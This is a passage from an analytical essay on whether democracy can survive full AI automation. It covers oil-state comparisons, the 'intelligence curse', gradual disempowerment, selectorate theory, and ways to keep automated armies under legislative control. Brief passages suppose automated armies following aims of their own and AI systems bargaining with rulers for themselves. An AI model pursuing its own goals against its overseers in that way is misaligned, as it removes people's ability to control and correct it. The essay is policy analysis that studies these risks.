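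Democracy has also survived the end of mass armies in several countries. Britain's last conscripts joined in 1960 and America's in 1973, and neither country took votes away afterwards. This is encouraging, but both governments still needed workers and taxpayers, and their smaller armies were still made up of people who could refuse an order.

### Whether democracy can outlast its causes

In 2021 the researcher Ben Garfinkel asked whether democracy would survive the end of the conditions that produced it. States have existed for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for only the last two hundred, so he thinks its recent success is weak evidence that it will last.

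Garfinkel builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's later argument that industrialisation made democracy less frightening to elites. Voters can divide an estate into small farms more easily than they can divide a car factory, and factory owners gained from schools that trained their workers. Refusing democracy also became more dangerous, because workers in cities could organise, strike and resist conscription. Automation could reverse both changes. Schools would no longer raise profits, strikes would threaten nobody, and a large population living on government payments would have good reason to demand more. Garfinkel would bet against democracy, though he stresses that nobody can predict this confidently.

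One step in von Knebel's argument could support the opposite conclusion. He cites Carles Boix's argument that elites accept democracy more readily when they can move their capital abroad, because voters then can't tax it heavily. Robot factories could move almost anywhere, so their owners might have little to fear from elections. Democracy would then survive partly because voters could no longer take much from the rich.

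Acemoglu and Robinson's original model can't settle how people's political power would change because it assumes that nobody can withdraw the vote once people have it. They defend this assumption by arguing that excluding people is difficult once political parties have formed. But they also describe a counterexample. France introduced universal male suffrage after the 1848 revolution, removed 2.8 million men from the electorate in 1850, and had a coup in 1851.

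The American South is a closer parallel to losing power gradually. Black men there gained the vote after the Civil War, while federal troops occupied the region, but their right to vote outlasted the troops' protection by only a couple of decades. The last troops stopped protecting southern state governments in 1877, and between 1890 and 1908 those states took the vote away through literacy tests, poll taxes and similar rules. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904.

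### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already depend more on oil than on their citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences. He suggested that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, that they can spend more on police and soldiers, and that their people are slower to move into jobs that help them organise.

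Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that oil-rich countries may differ from others for reasons unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil there in 1938. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, with some records going back to 1800. They found that countries didn't generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that countries became more democratic.

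Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect depends on the period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, and in Haber and Menaldo's own data, oil began to hold back democracy around that time. If this is right, whether rulers control the income from a valuable resource matters more than whether their country has one.

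Norway found oil in 1969, more than fifty years after all adult men and women gained the vote. Its parliament taxes oil profits at 78% and decides how to spend the returns from the national fund. Norwegians lost none of their political rights as the money came in. But most of them also have jobs and pay taxes, so the government has always depended on them.

Alaska's government came closer to relying on oil revenue alone. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, and for decades oil supplied most of its general revenue. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the oil fund's earnings on government services. Yet after the governor cut the yearly dividend in 2016, the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the money. Alaskans kept their elections throughout, but they live under a federal constitution that a governor can't suspend. Kuwait's citizens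 had no such protection in 2024, when their emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

These cases suggest that oil money is most dangerous where rulers receive it before voters can control them. That is reassuring for established democracies, although none of them has yet had an economy that runs without its people's work.

### The "intelligence curse"

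Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (the L Rudolf L of the previous section) apply the lesson of oil states to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Companies and governments now pay for schools, hospitals and roads partly because productive people make them richer and stronger. If AI systems produced the income instead, this incentive would disappear, and powerful people might neglect everyone else, as some rulers of oil states do.

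Drago and Laine think this can be avoided. They want to prevent AI disasters without putting a few people in charge of the technology, spread AI widely so that people remain useful, and strengthen democratic institutions before they come under pressure. Spreading AI widely could only help temporarily if machines eventually do all bottleneck work, but stronger democratic institutions would still matter.

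*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the comparison with oil states fails. Hazem Beblawi, one of the scholars who developed the theory of "rentier states", applied it to governments that live on income from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. A typical Gulf state owns the oil and sells it to foreigners. In a democracy with private property, citizens would own the AI systems, and the government would have to tax those owners. If they refused to pay or threatened to stop production, the government would stand to lose revenue, as it does when workers strike.

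Soldiers who occupied a fully automated data centre might have everything they needed to keep it running, whereas occupying a hospital doesn't give a government control of its surgeons' skills. The data centre's owners could protect themselves with passwords or by keeping systems abroad, but the government would then be bargaining with whoever controlled the machines. Most citizens would have no such leverage unless ownership was widespread.

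Goldstein and Salib also argue that narrow ownership of AI needn't make democracy less responsive. If one company owned all the AI systems, a majority could vote to seize it or tax it heavily. This is a good answer to the worry that voters would lack a motive to redistribute, but they assume that the police and army would enforce the vote.

The oil comparison is too optimistic in one respect, because even the richest oil monarchy needs people to guard its palaces and run its ministries, and has to keep enough of them loyal. In an interview with Forethought, economist Sam Hammond discussed the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government after scarcity. Only about a tenth of the country's residents are citizens, who receive generous benefits. Foreign workers do most of the work and have far fewer rights. If machines replaced the foreign workers, soldiers and officials, the country's rulers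 would depend on people even less.

### How states could drift away from their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose political power even if there were no coup and no AI system sought power. Governments would replace people with AI one job at a time, for ordinary reasons. An AI tax office would be cheaper, an AI army would keep up with a rival's, and neither would take bribes or form a faction.

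Each replacement also removes someone who could refuse an order. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The regime had assembled thousands of police and soldiers, but local commanders held them back, and the regime collapsed within weeks. Officials who process claims or enforce rules can also resist, on a smaller scale, when they notice that a rule is cruel and apply it gently. Automated police would not hesitate unless someone designed them to. Better surveillance could also let a government stop a march before it began.

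Elections could continue, but a minister who wanted to change a policy might have to ask an AI system what the current law was, how to word a new one and, later, whether it had worked. If nobody in her department could check the answers, she would have little ability to use her authority to decide.

People could lose influence over culture in a similar way. Until now, ideas have spread only through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to what other systems write. In 2023 a Microsoft chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. People posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and Kulveit and colleagues note that other companies' models could easily reproduce the personality. The episode did little harm, but it shows that a cultural pattern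 can spread partly through machines.

Human culture might still flourish even if people had little political power. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose cultures have little influence over the countries around them.

These losses could make one another worse, even if the response to each one is reasonable. Suppose people lose their wages and the government taxes AI companies to replace that income. The payments solve the immediate problem, but people now depend on the government, which no longer depends on their taxes. The companies also have more money to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If voters then ask the government to regulate what AI systems tell people, officials gain influence over what voters know.

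The same connections can work in people's favour. Voters can limit lobbying, and a free press can expose officials. Kulveit and colleagues show convincingly that one kind of loss could cause another, but not that the harmful effects would be stronger than the corrections. They propose tracking, for example, the share of major business decisions that AI systems make, which would help determine which effects are stronger.

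Goldstein and Salib expect political and economic corrections to prevail, as they did after Karl Marx predicted that industrial capitalism would end in crisis. They argue that if automation threatened most people's jobs, most voters would demand redistribution. People with enough money would remain the economy's main customers, so firms would still produce what they wanted. This argument is strong on income but weaker on power, because the workers who proved Marx wrong were becoming more valuable to employers and governments, whereas automation would make workers less valuable.

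### AI systems that work for voters

AI could also give citizens more political power. A personal assistant could read a two-thousand-page budget and tell someone which clause reduces her pension and how her representative voted on it. *Building Political Superintelligence* compares AI to the printing press, which the philosopher Condorcet credited with making modern democracy possible. If citizens had assistants as capable as the government's, laws too complicated for people to read would be much less of a threat.

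An AI assistant that faithfully follows its owner's wishes gives citizens more power only if they control it. If the best systems belong to ministries and large companies, making AI more obedient strengthens those organisations. Even a loyal assistant can only tell a voter that the government is ignoring her, and she still needs some way to make it respond.

### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep this leverage without doing useful work. Power can come from being needed for production or from being able to destroy something, and automation might spread the second kind while removing the first. They give the example of a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. They don't recommend this, and hope instead for a form of power strong enough to demand a say in government but too weak to destroy the world. They compare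 keeping power without useful work to going to the gym, which some people started doing when physical work declined and no longer kept them fit.

Goldstein and Salib argue that new technology could make revolution either harder or easier. It could give the state better surveillance, but it could also put powerful weapons within ordinary people's reach, which would give leaders more reason to make lasting concessions.

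A threat of this kind would be a poor substitute for a strike. A strike works only if many people join it, so it favours demands that many people share. One person with a virus can demand money for himself, and the people most willing to carry out such a threat are rarely those others would choose to represent them. Releasing the virus would also kill people the threat was supposed to empower. Governments would have a strong reason to watch everyone more closely, and most citizens would probably support them.

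Peaceful disruption would be safer. Dorrell notes that Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023, and that American dockworkers who went on strike in 2024 won protection against fully automated equipment. Both groups bargained while employers still needed them. People could use that leverage now to gain legal powers that don't depend on their work, such as seats on the bodies that control automated infrastructure.

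### Whether automation favours autocracies

Every ruler needs some people's support to stay in power. According to selectorate theory in political science, the number of supporters a ruler needs determines how he treats everyone else. Suppose a ruler of a million people can either divide $1 billion a year among his essential supporters or spend it on clean water, which is worth $5,000 a year to each resident.

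| Supporters the ruler needs | Each supporter's share of the cash | Value of clean water to each supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 million | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | $1 million | $5,000 |
| 500,001 | $2,000 | $5,000 |

A democratic leader who needs the support of half the population provides the public with water, while a dictator who needs the support of only a thousand officers and officials gives them cash instead. If AI systems replaced those officers and officials, the dictator might need the support of only ten engineers.

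Goldstein and Salib use this theory to argue that elected leaders will keep providing public services in the far future, since they will still need a majority. In an interview with Forethought, they also discuss how loyal AI soldiers and bureaucrats could make autocracy more competitive by removing the need for human supporters. The two claims are compatible because leaders have a strong incentive to serve a majority as long as elections decide who rules, but automation makes it easier to rule without elections.

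Von Knebel is more pessimistic. He argues that democracies spread because they grew faster, made better use of information and won most of their wars. Full automation could weaken these advantages. Dictators often make bad decisions because their subordinates are afraid to bring them bad news, but AI systems might report it honestly. Dictators might also be quicker to use dangerous systems, and could protect themselves from coups by replacing officers with machines. Democracies are already struggling. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a study in which only about a fifth of democracies that started to decline avoided collapse.

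Goldstein and Salib accept that AI will make the wisdom of large electorates less valuable, but they think democracy's ability to correct mistakes will become more important. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge without knowing which policy is best. A dictator with perfect information could still pursue terrible aims, and medical advances might keep him in power for centuries.

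This is a good reason to prefer democracy, but it doesn't show that democracies would outcompete their rivals. A government can be better for its citizens and still lose to a rival that builds weapons faster. Von Knebel's argument is about which governments survive, so the two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

Automated armies would also pose a new danger to dictators. A general who plans a coup has to persuade other officers, any of whom might betray him, but an automated army may obey whoever holds its passwords, or follow aims of its own. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI systems with their own goals might demand concessions from rulers, as workers once did. But the systems would be bargaining for themselves, so people would gain only if their interests happened to coincide with those of the systems.

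### Keeping control of the machines

From 1689 the English Parliament authorised the army's discipline for only about a year at a time. If it had let the law lapse, officers would have lost their legal power to punish mutiny in peacetime. The US Constitution similarly limits army funding to two years. Both rules worked because soldiers needed pay and officers needed legal authority. Robots need neither, so a modern version would have to be built into the machines. For example, automated forces could be designed to stop working unless the legislature and the courts each renewed their authorisation every few months.

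Such a system would also need independent engineers to check that the government hadn't installed a way around it. Requiring several bodies to approve an order would make a coup harder, but it could delay the response to an attack, so governments facing hostile neighbours would be tempted to weaken the rule. Keeping some human soldiers and police would be a cruder safeguard, as long as the machines couldn't overpower them.

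Broad ownership would help too. Trammell and Patel think the way to keep real power widely shared is to redistribute capital itself, not only income. Owning part of a data centre gives citizens a vote on who runs it, while a monthly payment gives them no control, even over whether it continues. But shares give people power only if courts enforce their rights as owners, so citizens would still need control over the government.

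Elections would need protection if AI systems ever gained the vote. Goldstein and Salib warn that AI voters would be cheap to create and easy to design with particular opinions, so whoever bought the most compute could buy the election. They suggest denying the vote to systems that only follow a person's instructions. The law could cap the combined vote share of systems with their own preferences, or limit how fast those systems reproduce. They think many of these rules belong in constitutions, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them. Countries would have to adopt the rules while people still held all the votes.
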